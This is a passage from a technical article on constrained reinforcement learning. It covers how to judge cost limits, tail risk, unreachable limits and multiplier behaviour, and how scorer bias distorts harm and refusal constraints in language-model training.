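| Average cost at the end | 24, against a limit of 25 | Whether the policy meets a limit on the mean; with an unconstrained run, whether that limit is binding or slack |
| Cost over all of training | 0.0312 per step, against 0.025 | How much harm training caused; no verdict on the constraint |
| Share of episodes above the limit | 10% | Whether the mean is the wrong statistic, if the safety rule concerns single episodes |
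| Size of the worst episodes | 150 | The same, if severity matters as well as frequency |

### Cost at the end and cost over training

The first two numbers are standard in work on simulated robots. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym and recommended reporting both. It defines the cost rate as the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of at most 0.025 means the average cost per episode was within the limit.

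The cost rate is a poor measure of the final policy's safety because it averages cost over all of training. If an untrained robot barely moves and incurs a cost of 5 per episode for the first half of training, then 40 per episode for the second half, its cost rate is 0.0225. That is below the threshold, but the final policy is 15 over the limit. A run with large swings in cost can also have the same cost rate as a steady one, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge.

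The two measures also diverged in the paper's experiments. Averaged over six tasks with the four-legged Doggo robot, the cost rates of two unconstrained algorithms, TRPO and PPO, were within 3% of each other. But at the end of training, TRPO's excess over the limit was 51% larger than PPO's.

Rates per step and per episode can also differ. In the walking tasks that *SHAPO* uses, each fall is a violation and ends the episode. If a robot falls after 300 steps in every early episode and after 900 steps in every later one, its violation rate per episode stays at 100%, while its rate per step drops by two thirds.

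### Single episodes

OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the costs of individual episodes from five seeds on four tasks, and compares algorithms by their largest violation and by how often cost stays below the limit. PPO-Lagrangian had larger extreme violations than a version with a PID multiplier. The plots pool episodes from all of training, so a long tail may come from early learning or from swings between checkpoints. Judging the final policy requires episodes from that policy alone.

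The plots also leave out data points beyond three standard deviations, which can remove exactly the episodes that matter. If an episode has only two possible costs and the higher one occurs with probability $p$, the higher cost lies

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the mean, however large it is. At $p = 0.1$ this is exactly 3. If the expensive episodes were any rarer, the filter would delete all of them, whether they cost 150 or 15,000.

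A constraint can be working even when many episodes exceed the limit. A binding constraint on the mean holds average cost at the limit, so if costs are spread evenly around it, about half of all episodes exceed it. In the two-action example, 57% of episodes did.

A limit on the mean restricts the tail only loosely. Because costs cannot be negative, a mean of 24 allows at most $24/150 = 16\%$ of episodes to cost 150 or more. To guarantee a share below 1% through the mean alone, the limit would have to be about 1.5. That would also rule out the ordinary episodes that cost 10, so the mean is the wrong quantity to limit here.

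### How many episodes a margin needs

In the example, the standard deviation of an episode's cost is $140\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 42$. The standard error of a 100-episode average is therefore 4.2, about four times the margin of 1. A 95% interval around a measured mean of 24 runs from about 16 to 32, so 100 episodes are too few to show that the policy meets the limit.

OmniSafe's 50-episode average exceeds 25 whenever six or more of the 50 episodes are high-cost, which happens 38% of the time. A worse policy, with one high-cost episode in eight, has a true mean of 27.5 and breaks the limit, but its 50-episode average would still fall below 25 about 39% of the time.

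To establish a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, the number of episodes must be about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 42}{m}\right)^2.$$

A measured margin of 5 requires about 190 episodes, and a margin of 1 requires about 4,800. Running this many episodes is often practical because the policy is fixed after training and evaluation needs no gradient updates.

Some summaries make this noise look like violations. Ray and colleagues record a violation of zero for any policy below the limit, so runs below the limit cannot offset runs above it. If the true mean is exactly at the limit and the standard error is 4.2, the average reported violation is 1.7. Across their 18 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's average violation was 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's. A figure that small may be noise, and the paper's standard is a violation of zero or "within noise of zero".

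Differences between seeds add a second source of error, which more episodes cannot remove. Let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation of the true average cost across seeds, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation across episodes within a seed. With $k$ seeds and $n$ episodes from each, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}}.$$

With $\sigma_s = 5$, $\sigma = 42$, and five seeds of 100 episodes each, the standard error of the average cost is 2.9. Unlimited episodes from the same five seeds would reduce it only to 2.2, while ten seeds of 100 episodes each would reduce it to 2.1. If two algorithms each have five such seeds, the difference between their average costs has a standard error of 4.1, so a gap of less than about 8 is weak evidence that one is safer.

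The average cost over seeds describes the training method, but a developer deploys one policy, so the number of seeds that met the limit is also worth reporting.

### What zero violations prove

If each episode breaks the safety rule with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

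$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a training run has no violations in 300 episodes, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 episodes without a violation. By the same calculation, if all five seeds meet the limit, up to 45% of future seeds could still fail.

The bound assumes that the episodes come from one policy and from the conditions in which it will operate. The last 300 episodes of a training log usually don't meet this assumption. Ray and colleagues used 30 episodes per update for their simpler robots. At that setting, the 300 episodes come from ten versions of the policy, and the bound applies only to the average of their violation rates.

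The true mean cost can also be much higher than the measured mean when no violations are observed. By default, Safety Gym's cost is at most 1 per step, so a 1,000-step episode can accumulate a cost of up to 1,000. If 1% of episodes reached that maximum and none appeared in the sample, the true mean would be about 10 higher than the measured one.

Even a violation rate known to be near zero is not enough to tell whether a constraint was slack or strongly enforced. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's average violation was only 2.1% of unconstrained PPO's, but its return was approximately zero. The violation figure alone would look much the same if the robot had never needed to go near a hazard. The unconstrained run shows that the constraint was strongly enforced, because PPO learned to walk, earned high returns and broke the limit without the constraint.

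### When the mean is the wrong statistic

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) applies the limit to every episode. The method adds the remaining budget (the limit minus the cost so far) to what the policy observes. Once an episode has used up its budget, every further step receives a fixed penalty instead of the usual reward, so there is no multiplier to read in the logs.

They compared it with other methods on a task where a simple robot must reach a goal, with a cost limit of 20. The table gives the costs of training episodes. One method limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes.

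| Method | What it limits | Task score | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Nothing | 2.89 | 16.18 | 52.0 | 55.1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Mean | 2.96 | 19.21 | 52.0 | 55.1 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | Worst 1% | 2.90 | 0.93 | 0 | 33.0 |
| Sauté TRPO | Every episode | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The constraint on the mean is slack, because TRPO met it without any penalty. This is expected, since the team set the limit at about the unconstrained policy's average cost. But at least a tenth of the episodes had a cost of 52 or more, with or without the constraint. A PID multiplier produced the same 90th percentile because it responds to the same mean.

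When the limit of 20 applies to every episode, it is no longer slack, because the unconstrained policy often breaks it. Sauté's task score was 0.12 lower than TRPO's, but the scores have standard deviations of around 0.5, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the stricter rule reduces return.

The percentiles also show failures that are not apparent from the low means. For the CVaR method, a 99th percentile of 33 implies that the worst 1% of episodes had an average cost of at least 33, so the method exceeded its own limit of 20. For Sauté, a 99th percentile of zero means that at most 1% of episodes had any cost. Since the mean is 0.19, those episodes must have had an average cost of at least 19, so some probably exceeded 20. The paper reports a few such outliers.

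Ranking algorithms by mean cost can also give the opposite order from ranking them by tail cost. On a robot-arm task with a cost limit of 10, TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 6.44 and a 90th percentile of 12.44. CPO had a higher mean, 9.95, but a lower 90th percentile, 11.69.

High-cost episodes may depend on the starting conditions rather than occur at random. In a double-pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues found that a constraint on the mean cost let the policy favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The policy was reliably unsafe from some positions even though the average cost was acceptable. An engineer can detect this by logging each episode's starting conditions with its cost.

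### What to log for limits on tails and single episodes

Checking a constraint on the tail takes far more episodes than checking one on the mean. The worst 1% of a 50-episode window is half an episode, and a violation that occurs in 1% of episodes is absent from 61% of such windows. Even with 1,000 episodes, the tail average covers only ten. The log should include that average and the number of episodes used to compute it, because the multiplier for a tail constraint responds to the tail average instead of the mean.

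A percentile is usually easier to compare between runs than the worst episode, since the largest cost tends to grow as a log gets longer. But percentiles are not very informative when the cost is binary. *SHAPO* keeps the usual constraint and changes the policy update by calculating each gradient at a slightly worse version of the current policy. Its analysis suggests this gives more weight to rare unsafe actions.

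In the SHAPO paper's tests, existing algorithms also lowered average cost, but only SHAPO consistently reduced cost in the tail. The paper measures the tail at the 95th percentile for a four-legged robot and at the 80th for a two-legged one, whose 95th percentile stayed near one. If an episode's cost is one when it ends in a fall and zero otherwise, a 95th percentile of one means only that more than 5% of episodes ended in a fall. The violation rate would be more informative and would avoid the choice of a percentile after seeing the results.

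When a limit applies to every episode, the useful records are the budget left at the end of each episode and the share of episodes that finish with a negative budget. A large unused budget suggests a slack constraint, but it can also occur when the policy's observations don't include the remaining budget. When Sootla and colleagues removed that information in the double-pendulum task, the policy stayed well below the limit and performed worse at the task, because it could no longer adjust its behavior to the budget it had left.

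### Limits with a stated confidence

Another approach keeps the limit on the mean but requires statistical evidence that the policy meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this to language models. A cost model, trained on human judgments of which of two answers is more harmful, gives each response a score. Training then requires

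$$\text{mean} + K(\delta) \times \text{standard deviation} \le d,$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure. The factor $K$ shrinks as the training batch and the later test set grow. With the paper's settings and $\delta = 0.1$, a batch of 128 responses and a test set of 4,000 give a $K$ of about 0.5. If the scores have a standard deviation of 4, the policy must keep its mean 2 below the limit.

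Here, a steady margin of 2 with a positive multiplier means the constraint is binding, because the sum on the left has reached the limit. The same readings would normally suggest a slack constraint whose multiplier is still falling. To distinguish the two cases, the log needs to include the standard deviation and $K$ as well as the mean.

After training, the method scores responses to 4,000 held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on the mean score. It returns the model if the bound meets the limit, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found". With $\delta = 0.1$, a run has at most a 10% chance of returning a model that breaks the limit, assuming that future prompts resemble the test prompts. The chance that a returned model is safe can still be lower than 90%. If every trained model were unsafe, up to 10% would still pass, and all of those would be unsafe.

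The guarantee covers the mean of the cost model's scores, not the tail or the true rate of harm. The policy that scores 150 in one episode out of ten could pass the same test. With 4,000 episodes and a measured mean of 24, the upper bound is $24 + 1.28 \times 42/\sqrt{4000} = 24.85$, just under the limit of 25. In the language-model experiments, the cost model still classed between 1% and 3% of the responses as harmful.

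Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by repeating the procedure 30 times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Every resulting model passed the test, and none broke the limit on a larger set of prompts. Zero failures in 30 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence, which is barely enough to support the promised 10%. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure implies because the trials drew their training prompts from the same pool and so were not fully independent.

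They also compared the method with Safe RLHF, which constrains the mean score without a safety allowance. Both methods produced a model that met the limit at 0, −4 and −7, but only the high-confidence method did at −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single trial, so the comparison can't establish how often either method fails. It does show that the two strictest limits were reachable, so Safe RLHF didn't miss them because they were impossible to meet.

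Even when the mean cost is bounded with high confidence, individual responses can still have high costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The simplest such constraint requires the share of responses above any given cost to be no larger than in a reference distribution. Checking it requires the score of every response, because two policies can have the same mean and standard deviation but very different tails.

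## Telling an unreachable limit from slow learning

If the multiplier climbs for a whole run and cost never falls to the limit, the limit may be impossible for any policy to meet, or training may not have found a policy that meets it. The penalty may also be too weak because the multiplier moves too slowly or has hit a cap. Cost and return usually narrow down the cause.

| Cause | Cost | Return | Multiplier |
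|---|---|---|---|
| No policy can meet the limit | Falls to a floor above the limit and stays there | Close to that of the safest policy | Rises at a constant rate |
| Training has not found a safe policy | Falls slowly, or sits on a plateau | Varies | Rises, more slowly if cost is falling |
| Step size too small | Close to an unconstrained run's | Close to an unconstrained run's | Still low, and rising slowly |
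| Cap reached | Levels off above the limit | Often higher than a safe policy's | Flat at the cap |

The two-action example with a limit of 3 belongs in the first row. With a step size of 0.035 and a multiplier that starts at zero, the first update adds $0.035 \times 37 = 1.295$, because the policy is still taking the risk every time. That is far above 0.171, so the policy switches to the safe action, which has a cost of 5. Each later update adds $0.035 \times 2 = 0.07$. After another 1,000 updates, the multiplier is about 71 and the cost is still 5.

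A slow multiplier, by contrast, leaves the run practically unconstrained until it has had time to grow. With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.00001, cost stays at 40 while the multiplier gains 0.00015 per update, so the multiplier needs 1,143 updates to reach 0.171.

A cap on the multiplier can also keep the policy from ever meeting the limit. If the limit is 25 and the cap is 0.1, the penalty for exceeding the limit is smaller than the reward lost by complying, so the policy keeps taking the risk however long it trains. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) proves, for constraints on individual data points, that bounding the multipliers is equivalent to letting the constraints loosen with a fixed penalty per unit, equal to the cap. Someone who caps a multiplier to stabilise training may therefore have loosened the limit without noticing.

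To rule out the last two rows, an engineer can repeat the run with a much larger fixed multiplier. If cost then drops below the limit, the limit is reachable and the original penalty was too weak. (Group standardisation can cancel the penalty at any multiplier, and a scorer that overstates harm can keep recorded cost too high, so both need checking first.)

The first two rows are harder to tell apart because cost can plateau in both. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes an example in which the policy at iteration 10 could keep the system safe only when it started in a small set of states, and failed when it started at high velocity. The paper attributes this mainly to inadequate training. By iteration 10,000, the set of safe starting states was close to that of an optimal controller that plans ahead with a model of the system.

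### A ceiling on the optimal multiplier

If an engineer already knows one policy that meets the limit with room to spare, the optimal multiplier can't be arbitrarily large. Call the known policy $\bar\pi$ and its margin $m = d - J_C(\bar\pi) > 0$. At the optimal multiplier, the highest value of the Lagrangian equals the best constrained return $J_R^*$, because the duality gap is zero. The known policy can't exceed that value, so

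$$J_R^* \ \ge\ J_R(\bar\pi) + \lambda^* m, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \lambda^* \le \frac{J_R^* - J_R(\bar\pi)}{m}.$$

The ceiling is the return the known policy gives up, divided by its margin. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove this for constrained Markov decision processes in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*. They consider the requirement mild because people usually know some strictly safe policy in advance. For example, a robot can often stand still, and a chatbot can refuse everything.

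In the two-action example with a limit of 25, the always-safe policy has a return of 4 and a margin of 20. The best constrained return is 7.43, which gives a ceiling of $3.43/20 = 0.171$, exactly the true multiplier. In practice nobody knows the best constrained return before solving the problem, but any upper bound on it will do. Using the maximum return of 10 gives

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{10 - 4}{20} = 0.3.$$

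When the upper bound is this loose, a very cautious policy is often better to use. A policy with a risky share of 0.4 has a return of 6.4 and a margin of only 6, so its ceiling is 0.6. The return of an unconstrained run can serve as the maximum only if that run found the best policy.

Suppose the logged multiplier is 1, well above the ceiling of 0.3, and cost is still 40. The limit is reachable, because the known policy meets it. The penalty is also strong enough, because every exact best response to a multiplier above $\lambda^*$ meets the limit. Optimisation theorists call this property an exact penalty. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) proves a version of it for a constraint that allows no violation at the end of an episode. The result covers only global optima, and a trained network may be far from one.

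By the same inequalities, if cost exceeds the limit by $v$, the policy's penalised return is at least $(\lambda - \lambda^*)\,v$ below the best available. Here the shortfall is at least $0.7 \times 15 = 10.5$, so the learner is either doing badly or isn't receiving the penalty.

There are several things a multiplier above the ceiling does not prove:

- If cost is already below the limit, the multiplier has probably just overshot and will come down.
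- If the known policy is a hand-written controller, the network may be unable to imitate it. The limit is then reachable in principle but perhaps not by this network.
- If the code rescales rewards, costs or gradients, the logged multiplier and the ceiling may be in different units.

The ceiling also disappears when the safest policy exactly meets the limit, because the margin in the denominator is then zero. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) has such a constraint, which requires the average of a non-negative quantity to be zero. As in Moskovitz and colleagues' argument about a limit of zero, the multiplier can never fall, and the policy becomes too cautious. The paper adds a small tolerance so that the multiplier can fall when the constraint is nearly satisfied. Without the tolerance, a multiplier that only rises does not show that the limit is unreachable.

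If no safe policy is known, a large multiplier can count as evidence against the limit, but only on the assumption that the current policy is the best response to it. Under that assumption, every other policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$d - J_C(\pi) \ \le\ \frac{J_R(\text{current}) - J_R(\pi)}{\lambda} - v.$$

With the limit of 3, the current return is 4 and the violation is 2. If no policy can earn less than zero, the fraction is at most $4/\lambda$, so every policy must have a negative margin once the multiplier passes 2, which happens at the 12th update. The argument is valid, but its assumption is what is in doubt, and it can't be confirmed from a log of cost and multiplier.

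### The minimum-cost run

The most direct check is to train only to reduce cost, ignoring the reward. If this run gets below the limit, the limit is reachable, and the resulting policy gives the return and margin needed to calculate the ceiling above. Cost should be measured on fresh episodes from the final policy, since a batch's cost can fall below an unreachable limit by chance.

Failure is much weaker evidence, because the fault may lie with the optimiser. Suppose the two-action example gains a careful action with a cost of 1, and the policy starts out choosing it with probability 0.001 and the safe action otherwise. Call the probability of the careful action $q$. With a sigmoid policy and step size $\kappa$, as in the earlier example of a rarely tried risky action, it grows at the rate

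$$\dot q = 4\kappa\,q^2(1-q)^2.$$

A limit of 3 is now reachable, since choosing the careful action half the time is enough. But with $\kappa = 0.01$, reaching it takes about 25,000 updates, and the cost is above 4.9 for 95% of them. Anyone who stopped the run after 20,000 updates would see a flat cost curve and conclude that the floor is 5.

Repeating the run with other seeds, more exploration, a larger network or a different algorithm makes a failure more informative. If quite different methods stop at the same cost, that cost is more likely to be the lowest achievable, although they could all have missed the same rare action. In language-model experiments by Chittepu and colleagues, Safe RLHF missed two strict limits that another method met, so one method's failure doesn't show that a limit is unreachable.

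With several constraints, the run has to reduce all the violations together, because separate runs that each minimise one cost can all meet their limits even when no single policy meets every limit. One way to do this is to put the costs on comparable scales and minimise the largest excess over any limit.

### Exact answers for small problems

When a problem has a manageable number of states and actions and the engineer knows how actions change the state, the engineer can use a linear program to find the lowest average cost any policy can achieve, without relying on the training optimiser. The limit is reachable exactly when this lowest cost is no higher than the limit.

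*Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) presents a faster method that also measures how incompatible the constraints are. The method describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time the policy spends on each combination of state and action. One set contains the occupancy measures that some policy can produce, and another contains those that satisfy the constraints, whether or not any policy can produce them. If the sets overlap, the limits are reachable.

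Each iteration finds a point $x_k$ in the first set by solving a slightly modified version of the task, then a point $z_k$ in the second by projection. It adds the difference to a running total:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k + z_k - x_k.$$

If the sets overlap, the two points converge to the same solution. If they don't, the running total grows without bound, much as a multiplier does under an unreachable limit. The difference between successive totals, $w_k - w_{k+1}$, then converges to the shortest shift that would make the constraint set touch the first set.

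For the two-action example with a limit of 3, the occupancy measure is just the shares of risky and safe actions. The constraint set is every pair $(x, y)$ with $40x + 5y \le 3$, and the nearest achievable point is $(0, 1)$, the always-safe policy. The drift therefore converges to

$$\frac{2}{40^2 + 5^2}\,(40,\ 5) \approx (0.0492,\ 0.0062).$$

Multiplying these entries by the costs of the two actions gives $40 \times 0.0492 + 5 \times 0.0062 = 2$, the amount the limit has to rise. For limits on average costs, the method also converges to an optimal policy for the shifted constraints.

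A steady drift can mislead because its value may hold for many iterations before changing to the final one. Grontas and colleagues therefore test the policy's occupancy measure rather than the drift. They declare a problem infeasible when the occupancy measure has almost stopped changing and still violates a constraint by more than a tolerance.

The test used a 25 × 25 grid with 45 obstacles, where an agent had to reach the opposite corner. One constraint capped the discounted probability of collision. The other capped a path cost, which is 1 if the agent never arrives and 0.396 if it takes the shortest route and ignores the obstacles.

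| Path limit | Collision limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | Reachable |
| 0.9 | 0.0002 | Reachable, with a longer path |
| 0.9 | 0.00002 | Unreachable; the agent avoids obstacles and heads for the goal only if it ends up nearby |
| 0.6 | 0.00002 | Unreachable; the agent seems to choose at random between a risky route and wandering in a safe area |

In the last row, a minimum-path run would succeed, and a minimum-collision run probably would too. Only the combination is impossible.

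"Smallest" means the shortest distance between occupancy measures, which may not be the least harmful change. The method also requires exact knowledge of the environment. The largest test problems had 5,000 states and 10 actions, far fewer than a simulated robot with continuous joint angles has, let alone a language model.

### One multiplier per state

A limit on average cost may be unreachable because of a few starting points. Suppose one car in ten starts too close to an obstacle to stop and incurs a cost of 100, while the rest can reduce their cost to 5 at best. The lowest possible average is 14.5, so a limit of 10 is unreachable even though 90% of the cars could meet it. A single multiplier then grows without bound, and the penalty eventually outweighs the reward in training for all the cars, including those that were never in danger.

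*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate constraint for each state. Its introductory example is emergency braking with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop, so a collision is certain if the obstacle is 30 metres away. A neural network outputs a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state $s$, and training raises $\lambda(s)$ where the expected cost from $s$ is above the limit.

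As in the SRMPC motion planner, a multiplier of zero marks a safe state, a positive finite one marks a state where the constraint restricts the policy, and one above a chosen threshold marks a hopeless state, where every update raises the multiplier.

That threshold leaves the original ambiguity in place for each state, because the multiplier also rises in a state where a safe policy exists but training hasn't found it. How fast it rises depends on the size of the violation and how often the state appears in training, so the multiplier for a rare state with no safe policy can stay under the threshold for the whole run.

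The network adds errors of its own, because neighbouring states share its parameters. Take a linear network with two states, A and B, whose feature vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. State A is hopeless and always exceeds the limit by 2, while B has a margin of 0.5. If both appear equally often, each update changes B's multiplier by

$$\eta\,(2 \times 0.8 - 0.5) = 1.1\,\eta.$$

B's own margin pushes its multiplier down, but the spillover from A is larger, so the multiplier climbs past the threshold. A safe state then gets the label "infeasible".

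Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in deep networks in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. According to the paper, generalisation can over-penalise safe regions near hazards, and as the policy changes which states it visits, the network can forget valid penalties for states that are still dangerous. On a navigation task, they mapped the multipliers from the older training method at several speeds. At high speed, the multipliers were almost uniformly high, so they no longer distinguished hazards from safe ground.

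The method first calculates what each multiplier should be after the update, then trains the network to match those values by regression. It also adds a quadratic penalty that responds to violations immediately. Across eight tasks with five seeds each, it gave the best overall balance of return and cost among the methods compared, and a version without the regression step oscillated more. The evidence that the multipliers are accurate is more limited and consists of heat maps from two tasks.

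Learned multipliers also have theoretical support. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) shows that a multiplier network can approximate the true sensitivity to each constraint if it is expressive enough to represent the optimal multipliers and simple enough to learn from the available data. This is consistent with the navigation findings, where training failed to find good multipliers. For any state above the threshold, a minimum-cost run that starts every episode there is a useful check, because the label was wrong if the run finds a safe policy.

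### Loosening the limit

Once a limit looks unreachable, someone has to change the limit, the task or the system. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, automate the first option. Training chooses a relaxation $u \ge 0$ and replaces the limit $d$ with $d + u$, while the designer supplies a function $h(u)$ that sets the cost of relaxing. The relaxation settles where

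$$h'(u) = \lambda^*(u),$$

that is, where the next unit of relaxation costs as much as it gains in return. Since $\lambda^*$ becomes very large near an unreachable limit, the relaxation moves the limit into the reachable range. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to policies.

With $h(u) = \beta u^2/2$, the rule becomes $u = \lambda/\beta$. Each limit loosens in proportion to its multiplier, so the constraints that most restrict return loosen the most. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) finds the same pattern when fine-tuning language models with a constraint on each training example.

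For a safety requirement, this is an uncomfortable rule. The multiplier measures how much reward the constraint costs, and has nothing to do with how bad a violation would be. In the two-action example, the method also loosens a limit that was reachable all along:

| $\beta$ | A limit of 3 becomes | A limit of 25 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25.2 |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 28.4 |
| 0.01 | 20.1 | 40 |

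With $\beta = 1$, the unreachable limit rises only to the lowest reachable value. With $\beta = 0.01$, the limit of 25 rises to 40, the cost of always taking the risk, so the constraint no longer has any effect. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the cost units. If an engineer divides all costs by ten without changing $\beta$, the multiplier becomes ten times larger and the relaxation, converted back to the original units, becomes a hundred times larger.

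Hounie and colleagues acknowledge that relaxing too much can be as harmful as relaxing too little. They respond that the designer controls $h$ and can penalize relaxation so heavily that reachable limits barely move. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro consider limits that were guesses to begin with, such as how to divide a budget among many users. Automatic relaxation seems reasonable for such limits, but much less so for a collision limit that came from a safety analysis.

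*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) describes an approach that suits safety better. In convex problems, the ordinary augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a quadratic penalty to the multiplier term, converges to the closest feasible problem. It shifts the constraints only as far as needed to make them reachable, then optimises the objective. A limit of 3 would become 5, but a limit of 25 would stay at 25 even if loosening it would greatly increase return. The paper's hierarchical version lets the designer name constraints that must hold exactly, so that only the less important ones are relaxed. Its only experimental support so far is a toy problem.

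The log should record the original limit next to the relaxed one, whichever method sets the relaxation. With $\beta = 0.05$ and an original limit of 3, cost settles at 6.4 and the multiplier at 0.171. An engineer who sees only the relaxed limit would conclude that the constraint is binding and satisfied, even though cost is more than twice the original limit.

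## Checking that the cost signal measures the harm

An error in the recorded cost moves the multiplier exactly as a real change in harm would. In the two-action example with a limit of 25, software that logged a cost of 20 for the risky action instead of 40 made the constraint look slack. With a limit of 15, the same error makes the constraint look binding and satisfied. Recorded cost is $5 + 15p$, where $p$ is the share of risky actions. Training settles at $p = 2/3$, where recorded cost is exactly 15 and the multiplier is $6/15 = 0.4$, but the true average cost is 28.3, almost twice the limit. The policy's return of 8.0 also looks good, but a policy that kept its true cost to 15 could achieve at most 5.71.

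No curve in this log measures the actual harm, so finding the error in the cost signal takes a second measurement. In language-model training, a person or a stronger model usually reads a sample of responses and labels the harmful ones.

### How bias shifts the limit

Let $h$ be the true rate of the harm and $b$ the mean bias, so that the scorer reports an average of $h + b$. The multiplier update compares this sum with the limit $d$. Han works out where a multiplier with a cap can come to rest, ignoring noise:

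- Between zero and the cap, it rests only if $h + b = d$, so the true rate is $h = d - b$.
- At zero, it rests if $h + b \le d$, so $h \le d - b$.
- At the cap, it rests if $h + b \ge d$, so $h \ge d - b$.

Training therefore steers the true rate towards $d - b$ instead of $d$. The table shows the consequences for a limit of 10%, assuming that an unconstrained policy does harm 20% of the time, the safest possible policy does harm 2% of the time, and the bias stays constant during training.

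| Mean bias | Effective limit, $d - b$ | Multiplier | True rate at the end | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Settles above zero | 10% | Binding, correctly |
| +0.04 | 6% | Settles above zero | 6% | Binding, but stricter than intended |
| +0.16 | −6% | Climbs to the cap | Depends on the cap | Unreachable |
| −0.04 | 14% | Settles above zero | 14% | Binding and satisfied, but really violated |
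| −0.12 | 22% | Falls to zero | 20% | Slack |

The true constraint is binding in every row. In practice, the bias can change as the policy changes, and the value that matters is the one at the final policy.

### A refusal constraint that only looked unreachable

Han tested this on Qwen3-VL-2B, the model used in the experiments on group standardisation. The runs had a 10% limit on helping with harmful requests and another on refusing benign ones, each with its own multiplier. The training set contained 120 harmful prompts, chosen because the untrained model answered them harmfully only some of the time, and 200 benign ones. The scorer was a frozen 4-billion-parameter language model that had not been trained for the task. For each response, it output a probability that the response helped with the harm or refused the request.

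A separate judge model, which never supplied the reward, labelled the trained model's responses to 1,037 held-out adversarial prompts and 100 held-out benign ones, along with a sample of training responses. In the training sample, the scorer overestimated refusal on benign prompts, giving an average probability of 0.18 when the labelled rate was 0.02. This bias of 0.16 lowered the effective limit on the refusal rate to −6%, which no policy can reach.

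The refusal multiplier climbed to 2.8 by the end of an 80-update run. This is close to the expected 3.2, since a step size of 0.5 and an apparent excess of 0.08 add 0.04 per update. At 0.04 per update, the multiplier would need 250 updates to reach its cap of 10, so the log shows a steady climb and no plateau.

A run with no limits refused only 2% of the held-out benign prompts, so the constraint was slack. An engineer would probably misdiagnose it as having an unreachable limit. A minimum-cost run might have led to the same mistake, because the same scorer would have measured its cost.

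The false alarm also weakened the other constraint, because a penalty on refusing benign requests makes the model refuse less in general, including when it should refuse.

### Correcting the level of the scores

Han corrected the reported probabilities to match labelled rates using isotonic regression, which sorts labelled responses by score and fits a step function that never decreases to the labels. If 2% of the responses with scores near 0.18 are refusals, the function maps 0.18 to 0.02. Han fitted it to responses from an unconstrained run on the training prompts, and about 200 labels per question reduced the bias to around 0.01.

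The map applies to the penalty and to the cost in the multiplier update, but the basic reward keeps the raw scores. The map is a step function that gives many different responses the same value, so applying it to the reward would erase the differences within each group that GRPO learns from. In a test with another scorer, applying the map to the reward as well raised harm from 5.7% to 7.0%.

The table gives averages over three seeds. Both constrained versions standardise reward and cost separately, so the multiplier reaches the policy.

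| Training | Harm, adversarial prompts | Refusals, 100 benign prompts | Final harm multiplier | Final refusal multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 8.9% | 1.3% | – | – |
| Limits with raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.10 | 2.42 |
| Limits with calibrated scores | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.92 | 0.00 |

Calibration lowered harm in every seed. The harm multiplier ended at almost the same value with and without it, so someone reading only that curve would have missed the improvement. Refusals rose from about 1% to 4% of benign prompts, well within the limit. With 300 benign prompts added from another benchmark, for 400 in total, the calibrated model refused at most 2%.

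Dropping the refusal limit is a simpler fix, but with unscaled advantages it left harm at 9.1% over three seeds, compared with 6.1% after calibration. This is probably because the harm scores were also biased. Their bias averaged −0.02 over a whole run but was −0.24 early in training, which made the effective limit 34% just when the multiplier should have been growing.

### Distorting the scores on purpose

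Han also created each kind of bias deliberately. These runs used Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for yes-or-no questions and measures levels of harm fairly accurately. Han inflated the scores by raising every probability to the power 0.3 and deflated them by cubing every probability. Neither transformation changes the order of the scores. The distortion affected only the penalty and the multiplier update.

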